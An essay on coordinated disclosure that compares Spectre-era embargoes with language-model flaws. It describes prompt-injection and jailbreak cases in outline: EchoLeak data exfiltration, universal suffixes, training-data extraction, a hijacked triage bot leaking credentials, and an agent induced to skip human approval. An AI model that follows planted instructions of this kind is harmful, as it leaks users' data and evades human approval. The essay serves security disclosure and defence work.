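In 2017, Spectre and Meltdown were new both as individual attacks and as a class, so a single embargo covered both. In language models, prompt injection has been public knowledge since September 2022, so the class can no longer be kept secret, and secrecy about it achieved little when Preamble tried it that year. But researchers still find instances that nobody else seems to have noticed, and keeping one secret can protect people while a developer prepares a block.

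### Five periods of secrecy

Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI by email on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Selvi (2022) writes in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* that the report stayed private until September, when Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack on Twitter. Within days, Twitter users had hijacked a GPT-3 bot that posted about remote jobs, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. Preamble published its report on 22 September, 142 days after the first email. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw, explained in a comment under a post by Schneier (2022) that the attack was all over the news and people were already using it. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* concedes that the flaw had no quick, easy fix and still existed when other people found it. An earlier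 public warning could have helped companies that were building products on GPT-3 during those months.

The universal-suffix researchers gave much shorter notice. They published on Thursday 27 July 2023, and Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The Center for AI Safety, which took part in the research, adds Meta to the list in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* and says the companies had taken "preliminary measures". Still, Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT on the day of publication, and it worked. In August, WIRED reported that each company had blocked the published attacks but not the general method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT.

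Zou and colleagues defended publishing the method and code, arguing that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any dedicated team would have found them eventually. They withheld some of the adversarial strings, though.

Another team waited much longer that year. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt told it to repeat a word. By 31 July the team had worked out that some of the output came from the model's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 training examples for about $200, some of which contained real people's contact details. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, when they judged it safe.

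The wait covered only the repeated-word attack. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) had already reported that models memorise some of their training text and that outsiders can recover it. In its blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team says that a filter could easily stop prompts that repeat a word many times, but that the model would still have memorised the data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered such data.

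The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) coordinated a case with many vendors in 2025. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, describes two ways to get a chatbot to break its rules that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. CERT/CC told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so OpenAI had 50 days to prepare and X had 17. The note says that vendors had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only vendor statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw. The note does not specify what the other companies changed, or when.

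EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best example of an embargo that worked. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee and make Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim published on 11 June. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a patch was ready in April, but engineers then found related problems. Adir Gruss of Aim thought the total of nearly five months was on the "very high side". Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

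*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that got past several safeguards in turn, including a classifier meant to detect injections. Microsoft could repair it because restoring one of those safeguards would stop the attack, even if the model remained as susceptible to injection as before. The wider class of flaws remained open, and Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

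### What attackers know and can find out

An embargo relies on attackers not knowing about the flaw and not finding it soon. Attackers have known about prompt injection and jailbreaks as classes for years, so neither class meets this condition. Whether a specific instance meets it depends on how hard that instance is to find.

Gruss told Fortune (2025) that Aim spent about three months on reverse engineering to find EchoLeak, so Microsoft had reason to hope that nobody else would finish the same work that spring. The repeated-word trick was much easier to find by accident. In early August 2023, before OpenAI received the draft, several other researchers found it independently, and at least one described it on Twitter. According to Nasr and colleagues, these researchers did not realise that the output was training data. The 90-day embargo therefore protected the explanation of the attack,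 although the method was already public.

Finding new instances has also become easier because AI systems do much of the searching. In an early example that Scientific American described in 2023, researchers told one chatbot to act as a research assistant and devise jailbreaks for others. These jailbreaks worked 42.5 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 61 percent on Claude 2. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was far more successful than human attackers, and published tools could produce thousands of working prompt injections against a small model. Finding a new jailbreak now takes little more than a downloaded model and some computing time.

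Finding a new Spectre variant has usually required far more skill than finding a new attack on a language model. Even Prescher, who reproduced Meltdown in one night, was a former Intel engineer. AI may well reduce this difference. OpenAI says in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that its systems have already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software. If AI systems become equally good at finding processor flaws, it will also be harder to keep such flaws secret for seven months, as happened in 2017.

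#### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that anyone has used Spectre against a real victim. In early 2018, the antivirus testing company AV-TEST collected more than 100 files that tried to exploit Spectre or Meltdown, most of which seemed to be versions of published demonstrations. In 2021, the security researcher Julien Voisin found a working Spectre exploit on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. It could read the file of password hashes on an unpatched Linux machine, but it seemed to come from a commercial tool that companies use to test their own defences.

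Such attacks leave few traces, so some may have gone unnoticed. A simpler explanation for why few are known is that criminals have no reason to read kernel memory at five bytes per second when they can trick an employee into revealing a password.

Prompt injection is easier to use, and people have used it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 academic papers from 14 institutions. That month a hacker also slipped a prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud data. Amazon said no customers lost anything.

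A more serious attack followed in February 2026. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack the bot through the title of a bug report and then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported this privately on 1 January, received no answer and published on 9 February. Cline switched off the bot within an hour but failed to revoke one of the exposed credentials. Eight days later, someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's program that installed another AI agent on users' machines. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

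These attacks did less damage than an exploited EchoLeak could have done. But they show that outsiders try injections on ordinary products, which makes it risky to leave a known instance unblocked for months. An application developer whose hijackable bot is connected to valuable credentials cannot assume, as companies reasonably could with Spectre, that a slow, careful repair will do customers little harm.

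### What a delay can produce

Developers have often used the period before public disclosure to block one instance of a class-wide flaw. Besides EchoLeak, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI repaired a flaw in its Deep Research agent before the security company Radware published it. The flaw could have let attackers take data from users' Gmail accounts.

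None of this happens if the developer ignores the report, as Cline did. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI in April 2023 about a way to make ChatGPT leak a user's conversation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reports that he got no response and eventually published the details, and that OpenAI then added checks that reduced the problem but didn't end it. In both cases, publication led the developer to act after a private report had not. A researcher should therefore set a publication deadline at the start, even for a flaw that would be dangerous to publish.

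A developer may also block only some of the attacks reported to it. Tenable, a security company, reported several ways to steal ChatGPT users' private information through prompt injection. It did most of its research on GPT-4 and found that some of the weaknesses were still present in GPT-5.

No period of private disclosure, including Preamble's 142 days, has produced a fix for a whole class of flaws. Kolter said there was "no obvious solution" to the suffixes, since researchers had spent nearly a decade failing to stop similar attacks on image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, held while Preamble's report was still private. The participants expected that repairing a flaw in a model might require expensive retraining or be impossible, so developers would be more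 likely to leave systems with known flaws running. They also warned that a mitigation for one version of a model might not work on another. A developer that uses an embargo to mitigate a flaw in its current model may therefore have to repeat that work for the next one.

Public disclosure helped a great deal in producing the best mitigations so far. The public competition in indirect injection, the AgentDojo tests and the CaMeL design all came after September 2022, with contributions from researchers outside the model companies, who could not have worked on a problem they had not heard of. On a smaller scale, work on Spectre sped up in 2017 once the companies inside the embargo started talking to one another. OpenAI did much of its later work on injection in private, but it tested the results against attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

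### Who would have to know

Intel, AMD and Arm could list most of the companies that had to change something after Spectre, though they told many of them too late. For a language-model flaw, the number of companies that need to be told depends on where the change has to be made.

Only Microsoft needed advance warning of EchoLeak, because it ran the service, controlled the software around the model and could repair both without asking its customers to do anything. When a jailbreak works on many models, more companies need warning. CERT/CC's note has entries for seven companies. It also names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no date on which anyone told Microsoft. A developer that isn't told directly has to hope that the supplier of its model passes on the warning.

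Application builders are much harder to reach. Thousands of companies connect models to email, files and customer records, and nobody has a list of them. Microsoft's repair to its own product did not protect competitors who had made the same mistakes. In June 2025, TechSpot reported the researchers' warning that other systems, including Salesforce's Agentforce, might have similar weaknesses. In September, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an injection flaw in Agentforce that also let attackers send data out through a web address the product trusted. Without the embargo, Salesforce could have been warned in January and started looking then, though it might not have found the flaw any sooner.

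Nobody can list everyone who holds downloaded weights. Nasr and colleagues sent drafts to the makers of the open models they studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, but those makers had no way to recall or update copies on other people's machines. In the suffix case, attackers could also use open models to search for suffixes. An embargo that included everyone with a copy of Vicuna or Llama 2 would have included anyone who wanted to run the search, so it would have been the same as publishing.

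#### One report for several companies

The staggered dates in CERT/CC's note suggest that someone needs to tell all the affected companies at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But companies that receive a report don't pass it on by default, so a person who finds a jailbreak that works on every leading model has to report it separately to each developer. Some researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to send such a flaw, and the answer was often several places with different requirements.

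FLARE-AI, a proposed system, lets a researcher write one report and choose which developers, coordinators and registries receive it. Its designers developed it with CERT, the security research organisation MITRE and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would have solved the practical problem in VU#667211, because X could have received the report on the same day as OpenAI.

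Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, support a more automatic arrangement that Longpre and others proposed earlier. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the relevant labels. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to anything that affects cybersecurity. This is a good way to distribute reports of flaws that are already public or blocked. For an embargoed flaw, it has the drawback that Manion saw in large groups, because a subscriber who only wants to stay informed adds to the risk of a leak without helping to defend against the flaw. For unblocked flaws, a centre would need a much shorter list, limited to organisations that can change an affected product.

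Some of the largest developers already have a private channel. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that companies had no trusted forum for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Meta and Amazon, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agreement works, because the exchanges are confidential.

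The forum's membership has the same kind of gap as the 2017 embargo's. The forum did not include DeepSeek, the only company whose answer appears in CERT/CC's note, or the many small companies that build on members' models. Adding Chinese developers would mean dealing with China's rule that companies must report flaws in their products to the government within two days. It is unclear whether that rule covers jailbreaks. A company might argue that it doesn't by saying, as DeepSeek did of its own jailbreak, that a jailbreak is not an architectural flaw.

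Governments may also get earlier notice than they did in 2018. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography before telling the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, however, argued that nobody can count on such discoveries staying in one country or a few laboratories.

### Preparing and releasing the defence

Defences for hosted models are easier to prepare in secret than defences for Linux. Linux's public patches revealed Meltdown, but OpenAI or Microsoft can add a filter on its own servers without publishing any code. Nobody seems to have discovered EchoLeak by watching Microsoft repair it, although the repair took months and several attempts.

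The secrecy isn't perfect, because people who test a chatbot every day will notice when a prompt that used to work no longer does, and they can try small changes to find out what the new filter blocks. This matters most when one company deploys its filter weeks before the others. An attacker who notices that a story-based jailbreak has stopped working on one service has a good reason to try it on the rest. Open-source applications have the same problem as Linux, since anyone can read their patches.

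Mitigations are also easier to release when the vendor hosts the model. Once Microsoft had changed Copilot, every customer had the change, whereas owners of vulnerable processors had to install updates that sometimes broke their machines. Coordinating a release date among several vendors still takes work, and in CERT/CC's case there is no sign that the companies changed their services together. People who have downloaded a model's weights may never apply the mitigation.

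Whether an embargo makes users safer also depends on what they could have done with the information. Had Microsoft's customers known about EchoLeak in January, they could have disconnected Copilot from outside email until the patch was ready. Some companies with sensitive data would surely have done so. But news of the flaw would also have reached attackers, and most customers would probably have left Copilot connected. Since nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak, secrecy seems to have been the better choice, though five months was a long time to rely on it.

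Ordinary users have no system they can disconnect to avoid harm from a jailbreak. The people it may harm are usually not the model developer's customers and cannot protect themselves by reading about it. They gain nothing from early publication of a working prompt, so the case for a delay is stronger if the developer can use the time to block the prompt.

### When an embargo is worth having

The table applies Intel's five premises to language models.

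| Premise | Secrecy about an instance | Secrecy about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't know and won't soon find out | Plausible for weeks or months if the instance is hard to find | False since 2022 |
| The delay produces a defence | Often true if the developer responds | No private period has produced a fix |
| Few people have to act | True for one hosted product, less so for a jailbreak shared by many models | False, because it includes every application builder and holder of weights |
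| Preparation doesn't reveal the flaw | Mostly true for hosted models | There is nothing left to reveal |
| Everyone can release together, and users benefit | True for one hosted product, but several vendors need a common date | False, and secrecy stops people from limiting what their models can reach |

An embargo is therefore worthwhile for an instance that a developer can block soon, or one that affects several vendors who need to act together. It should usually be short, because developers can filter a known string within days, and a few weeks should be enough to tell several companies and agree on a date. EchoLeak needed longer because Microsoft had to change the application around the model. Ninety days is a reasonable maximum for most cases, but a researcher has no reason to wait that long if the developer has already blocked the instance or stopped answering.

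When nobody expects a way to block an attack, a long embargo mainly keeps information from people who could reduce their exposure. Anyone who runs an email assistant should know that prompt injection remains possible, even if they don't know the wording of the latest attack. A researcher can tell them this on the first day without revealing an attack that still works.

### Techniques that produce many instances

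The best objection to this view is that a new technique for exploiting a known class of flaw can matter as much as a new class. In July 2023 everyone who followed chatbots knew that jailbreaks existed, but people had to write most of them by hand, which took time and ingenuity. Zou and colleagues published a program that could produce them without limit. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, told Metz that their paper was "a game changer".

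Other people also reuse published methods. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that universal suffixes still transferred to much newer models. In 2026, the researchers who compared training data from PISmith and RL-Hammer ran both tools as published, and a criminal could do the same. Releasing a technique may therefore cause much greater incremental harm than releasing any one attack string, and that harm may continue for years after every published string has stopped working.

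This is a good argument for giving techniques an embargo of their own, longer than the few days that the companies had in 2023. Within about six weeks of the suffix paper, other researchers had published filters that caught most of the strings by measuring how improbable the text was, since ordinary users rarely type such nonsense. If the companies had received the paper a month or two earlier, they could have had such a filter running by the time the paper was published.

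The benefit would have been temporary, because by that autumn researchers had developed automated methods of writing readable jailbreaks, which this kind of filter doesn't catch. Zou and colleagues were also probably right that another team would have published something similar before long, since the underlying ideas were already in the literature. This evidence seems to justify a delay of a month or two, but waiting for a complete defence would probably mean never publishing.

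Since then, AI attackers have begun to find general techniques as well as individual attacks. GPT-Red discovered the "fake chain of thought" attack inside OpenAI, and by the time OpenAI described it publicly, the company had a model that usually resisted it. This had the effect of an embargo, but only for OpenAI. The same technique may work on models from other developers, who would need the same head start to protect their users. Private sharing between laboratories could help most in such cases, because the recipients are few, they can train against the attack at once, and nobody outside has yet published it.

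## How to record and announce a flaw that stays open

Telling users the status of a public flaw is easy when an update removes it, but in January 2018 no update could remove Spectre or Meltdown. VentureBeat quotes the solution in CERT/CC's first notice: "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." In the same notice, CERT/CC recommended software updates but warned that they would only mitigate the hardware flaw. It dropped the advice about replacement a day later.

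### A true statement that few could use

An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat about the change and said that CERT/CC had corrected "some inaccuracies". CERT/CC said that it was "not currently recommending hardware replacement" and wanted to give accurate advice that people could act on. It also changed its account of the cause, from design choices in the processor to a "complex interaction" between processors and operating systems.

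The first account was closer to the truth because the leak came from the processor, although operating systems made Meltdown worse by putting the kernel in every program's address space. That July, Manion, who wrote the notice with a colleague, told the Senate that fully resolving most of the variants would require newly designed processors.

The advice was not wrong, but it was useless, because anyone who replaced a vulnerable laptop in January 2018 would almost certainly have bought another vulnerable one. CERT/CC eventually listed 46 vendors and marked only three as unaffected, including Raspberry Pi, which made small, cheap computers whose processors did not use speculative execution.

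In its revised notice, *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), CERT/CC concedes that replacing the processors in existing computers is "not practical". But it advises organisations buying new computers to consider how long the flaw will probably last in the available hardware and how much the patches will slow each chip. CERT/CC thus kept the unwelcome fact that the flaw remains in the hardware, and addressed it to buyers, who could act on it. It also kept a mention of "some application updates". Intel had wrongly called this inaccurate, as browsers needed their own updates.

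### What "in place" means

On 17 July 2018, Thune and Walden wrote to CERT/CC about the words companies had used for their patches. Several companies had defended the embargo by saying that patches should be "in place", "delivered" or "implemented" before the public learns of a flaw. Thune and Walden agreed with that aim but questioned whether the companies had described their patches precisely. They wrote that an "available" patch merely exists, whereas the other words imply that people have installed it. MeriTalk quotes their worry that such language could make attacks more likely "by providing a false sense of security".

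CERT/CC replied on 26 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Deployment*, a chapter of CERT/CC's disclosure guide, reproduces part of the exchange. CERT/CC agreed that vendors should not overstate how many people have installed a patch. It explained that some systems are never patched because users never hear of the patch or cannot install it, suppliers do not pass it on, or owners decide to accept the risk. It added that nobody can privately warn everyone affected, so a public announcement is usually the best way to reach them.

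With a hosted language model, the company that writes a mitigation also installs it, so the difference between available and installed almost disappears. But installing a mitigation still doesn't remove the flaw. Even if every owner had installed every patch in 2018, their processors would still have executed instructions speculatively. The letter did not raise this second difference, but the phrase "in place" can obscure it as easily as the first.

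### How processor flaws entered the catalogues

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a number so that people know they mean the same one. Spectre variant 1 is CVE-2017-5753, variant 2 is CVE-2017-5715 and Meltdown is CVE-2017-5754. Each number covers a technique that works on several makers' chips. Later variants received their own numbers, sometimes more than one. Retbleed, for example, has one for AMD and another for Intel.

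A number identifies a flaw but does not show which products have it. CERT/CC tried to show this by giving each vendor a status. It marked 36 of the 46 vendors as affected, each by all three flaws. These included AMD, although Lipp and colleagues could not get Meltdown to work on any AMD chip. Samsung's chip division still has the status "Unknown", dated 5 January 2018, although Kocher and colleagues had confirmed Spectre on a Samsung phone processor. CERT/CC revised the notice as late as 2022 but never received a statement from any of the vendors.

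The notice also rates the flaws' severity on CVSS, a standard ten-point scale. The base score is 4.4, and two adjustments lower it to 3.4. One adjustment is for having an "official fix", without which the score would be 4.0. The other options in the version of CVSS that CERT/CC used were a temporary fix, a workaround and no remedy. None of the four options describes a mitigation that people will need for as long as they own the machine.

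A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes the kinds of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities, but in 2018 it had no suitable category for Spectre. CERT/CC's notice on variant 4 and a related flaw, *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks* (2018), used a general category for leaks through timing. CVE Find's *CWE-1423 Detail* (2024) dates a category for leaks through shared prediction records to 29 February 2024, six years after Spectre became public. A broader category, MITRE's *CWE-1420*, covers any leak through work that the processor discards. These entries gave the class a name, but an owner cannot use them to determine whether a particular computer is safe.

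### The status line in Linux

The Linux kernel reports a machine's status for each major processor flaw in a short text file that anyone using the machine can read. *Spectre Side Channels*, part of the kernel's documentation, lists three possible lines for the Spectre variant 1 file.

| Line | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Not affected | The processor does not have the flaw |
| Vulnerable: __user pointer sanitization and usercopy barriers only; no swapgs barriers | The kernel protects the dangerous code that developers have found, but its defence against a 2019 variant is off |
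| Mitigation: usercopy/swapgs barriers and __user pointer sanitization | The kernel is using all its defences against variant 1 |

The 2019 variant concerns swapgs, an instruction the kernel runs when it takes over from an ordinary program. The instruction makes a register point to the kernel's data instead of the program's. Without barriers, an attacker can train the processor to skip this step speculatively, so that the kernel briefly uses an address the attacker has chosen.

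Each line shows whether the processor has the flaw and names any mitigation in place, so that an administrator can look up the mitigation's limits. No line is marked "Fixed", because a mitigated processor still has the flaw. According to the documentation, developers add protections against variant 1 case by case, with "no guarantee" that these cover every attack.

The line also solves the problem in Thune and Walden's letter, because it shows the defences running on that machine rather than the ones a vendor has released. If a full mitigation needs a microcode update that the owner has not installed, the kernel reports the machine as vulnerable.

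The format has faults, though. One value for variant 2 is "Mitigation: None", which means the machine is vulnerable, so a program that only searches for the word "Mitigation" will wrongly count it as protected. The variant 2 line also reports separately on related attacks. It can begin with "Mitigation: Enhanced IBRS" and end with "BHI: Vulnerable", which means Branch History Injection still works.

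A more serious fault is that the line has no date and mentions no test. In June 2022, a machine with the line "Mitigation: Retpolines" seemed well protected against variant 2. After Retbleed was published in July, the same line was much weaker evidence that the machine was protected.

### A weakness without an owner

CWE has had a category for prompt injection for some time. MITRE's *CWE-1427* calls it "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and the catalogue places it under command injection, a separate category from SQL injection within the wider group of injection flaws. The name implies that a careful developer could neutralise the input properly, as with SQL injection, but David C warned against expecting that kind of cure here. *CWE 1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, reproduces the category's description, which supports his warning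 by saying that a model often has no way to tell which prompt language is malicious.

CVE's organisers have been working out when an attack on an AI system should receive a CVE number. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group thinks most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security*, by the security company Zafran, reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not receive a number, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could.

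The argument for this approach is that readers should be able to act on a CVE record. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a vulnerability database, reproduces an example from August 2026, CVE-2026-18733. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools let an AI agent run commands on a computer after a person approved them. An attacker's prompt could make the agent set the "non_interactive" option to true, which skipped the approval. The record lists the product, the affected versions and the remedy, upgrading to version 0.8.0. A record for the general flaw that language models follow planted instructions would have to list nearly every model, and it could not list a version without the flaw.

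The harm also depends on the application. The same model may be harmless in a program that only summarises public web pages and dangerous in one that can run commands. On this view, prompt injection is a weakness, and a vulnerability is a place where a product allows that weakness to cause damage. EchoLeak has a CVE number because it is a vulnerability in this sense.

This approach works for individual vulnerabilities but leaves nobody responsible for the class of flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities that cite the prompt injection category, the newest from November 2026. Customers who find no record for a particular assistant may conclude that it is safe, when perhaps nobody has reported anything. If they do find a record, they may think that installing the upgrade ends the problem. Universal suffixes fit the catalogue even less well, since their main effect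 is to get past a refusal.

A CVE number can cover more than one product. Spectre's CVE-2017-5753 covers a technique that works on chips from many companies, each of which had to respond separately. CVE's organisers could likewise give a number to a new injection technique. But a number for the whole class would not help much, because people already know what "prompt injection" means. Customers need a current status for each product, like the Linux line, and the company that sells the product is the obvious one to publish it.

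### Two proposals for recording AI flaws

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The developer must use the card to state the model's intent (what it is for and how well it should work) and its scope, including known limitations. A flaw is unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. Someone who finds one submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. If the developer accepts the report, the system keeps the samples and tests later versions of the model with them in case the flaw returns.

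Developers can use the scope section to admit that a flaw is permanent. Cattell and colleagues want it to separate fundamental flaws that nobody can correct from those that may take several years to correct. But developers can also use it to easily avoid dealing with a flaw. One of the sample statements describes a model with no protections and declares prompt injection out of scope. Once a card includes that statement, an injection is no longer unexpected, so the panel would have no reason to accept a report of one.

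Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause as a partial answer. If enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use become reportable even if the developer never intended it. Their proposal to put exact measures in the card is more useful for prompt injection. In their example, a developer promises that a malware detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten. The developer of an agent could similarly promise in its card that attacks succeed less than 1 percent of the time on a named test. The flaw would remain, but if the promise was false, an outsider could show it.

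FLARE-AI provides a standard form for recording a single discovery. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms vary greatly, with seven fields in one of OpenAI's and 53 in one from MITRE. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, then see only the questions that apply. They can report any breach of a stated or implied policy, so a developer cannot exclude a flaw by calling it expected.

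Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI without a central store of reports, partly because one would attract attackers. It therefore cannot show whether a flaw is still open six months later. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Cattell and colleagues' repeated testing would supply some of the missing history, but only for flaws the developer or the panel had accepted.

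### "Never solved" and "fixed"

Since late 2025, developers and agencies have openly acknowledged that prompt injection remains unsolved. In November 2025, Anthropic said that no browser agent is immune to it. In December, OpenAI compared it with scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month.

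In headlines about particular products, by contrast, news outlets have announced that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and that OpenAI fixed flaws that exposed conversations and Gmail data. These claims can be accurate when they refer to a single attack, and the Strands upgrade may well fix that flaw permanently. But in the case Rehberger reported, the headline used "fixed" even though OpenAI's changes reduced the leak without ending it.

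Neither kind of statement is enough for a customer. "Fixed" may give the false sense of security that Thune and Walden described. "It may never be solved" has the same defect as CERT/CC's first notice, because it is probably true but does not help anyone decide whether to connect an assistant to the company's email. In a better announcement, the developer would say which attack it has blocked and in which version, warn that other text can still hijack the assistant, and explain how to limit what the assistant can reach.

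### An example status entry

The entry below is for an imaginary email assistant, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Example Mail Assistant 4.1, hosted, using the model released on 3 November 2026 |
| Class | Prompt injection (CWE-1427): vulnerable, with mitigations |
| Instances blocked | Hidden text in calendar invitations (12 October 2026); data sent out through image addresses (9 November 2026). Altered versions may still work. |
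| Test used | 200 email tasks with 20 attempts at each, by an automated attacker that saw the assistant's replies and revised its text. All safeguards were on. |
| Attack success rate | 1.2% of attempts; at least one success in 9% of tasks |
| Boundary in place | Software outside the model requires the user's approval before the assistant sends mail outside the company or opens a web address. |
| Residual risk | Planted text can still falsify a summary or send confidential material to the wrong colleague. Users may approve a harmful message. |
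| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model changes or a new variant appears |

The record lists the class of flaw before the blocked instances so that readers don't take a list of repairs to mean the flaw is fixed. New variants kept appearing after January 2018, so an owner who had dealt with the first three still had more to deal with. The instances need their own field because a defence may stop only some attacks. An owner who knew only that a machine was "patched" could not tell whether it had only separate page tables, which stopped Meltdown but not Spectre, or also had defences against Spectre.

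A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it. Cloudflare's designers relied on the speed of one early attack until Schwarzl and colleagues built a much faster one. The entry gives two rates because attackers can try again, as Trujillo and Yan did with an interrupt that usually missed.

The boundary field has to state what enforces the boundary, so that customers know when it has failed. Site isolation in Chrome depends on the processor to keep programs apart, and Foreshadow broke that kind of separation on some Intel chips. An approval step that exists only as an instruction to the model does not belong in this field.

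AMD, Intel and Arm disagreed about whether Trujillo and Yan's attack needed a response. Each company may have had good reasons, but its customers could have reasons to decide differently. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs has more to lose than someone with a laptop. A description of the residual risk lets customers decide for themselves.

Samsung's "Unknown" shows why an entry needs a review date. Retpolines lasted for years, but a developer may replace a model within weeks, so three months is a long time for a test result to stay current. If the date passes and the company has not updated the entry, customers also have a simple warning sign.

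Companies would have some reason to choose an easy test and publish a flattering rate. Naming the test makes this easier to notice, and a panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could settle disputes. Attackers would learn little from such an entry, since it includes no working attack and they already assume injection is possible.

The developer of a model that anyone can download can complete only part of the entry. It can report how the model performed on a test without added safeguards, but each company that builds a product on the model would have to fill in the boundary and the residual risk, and repeat the test with its own safeguards.
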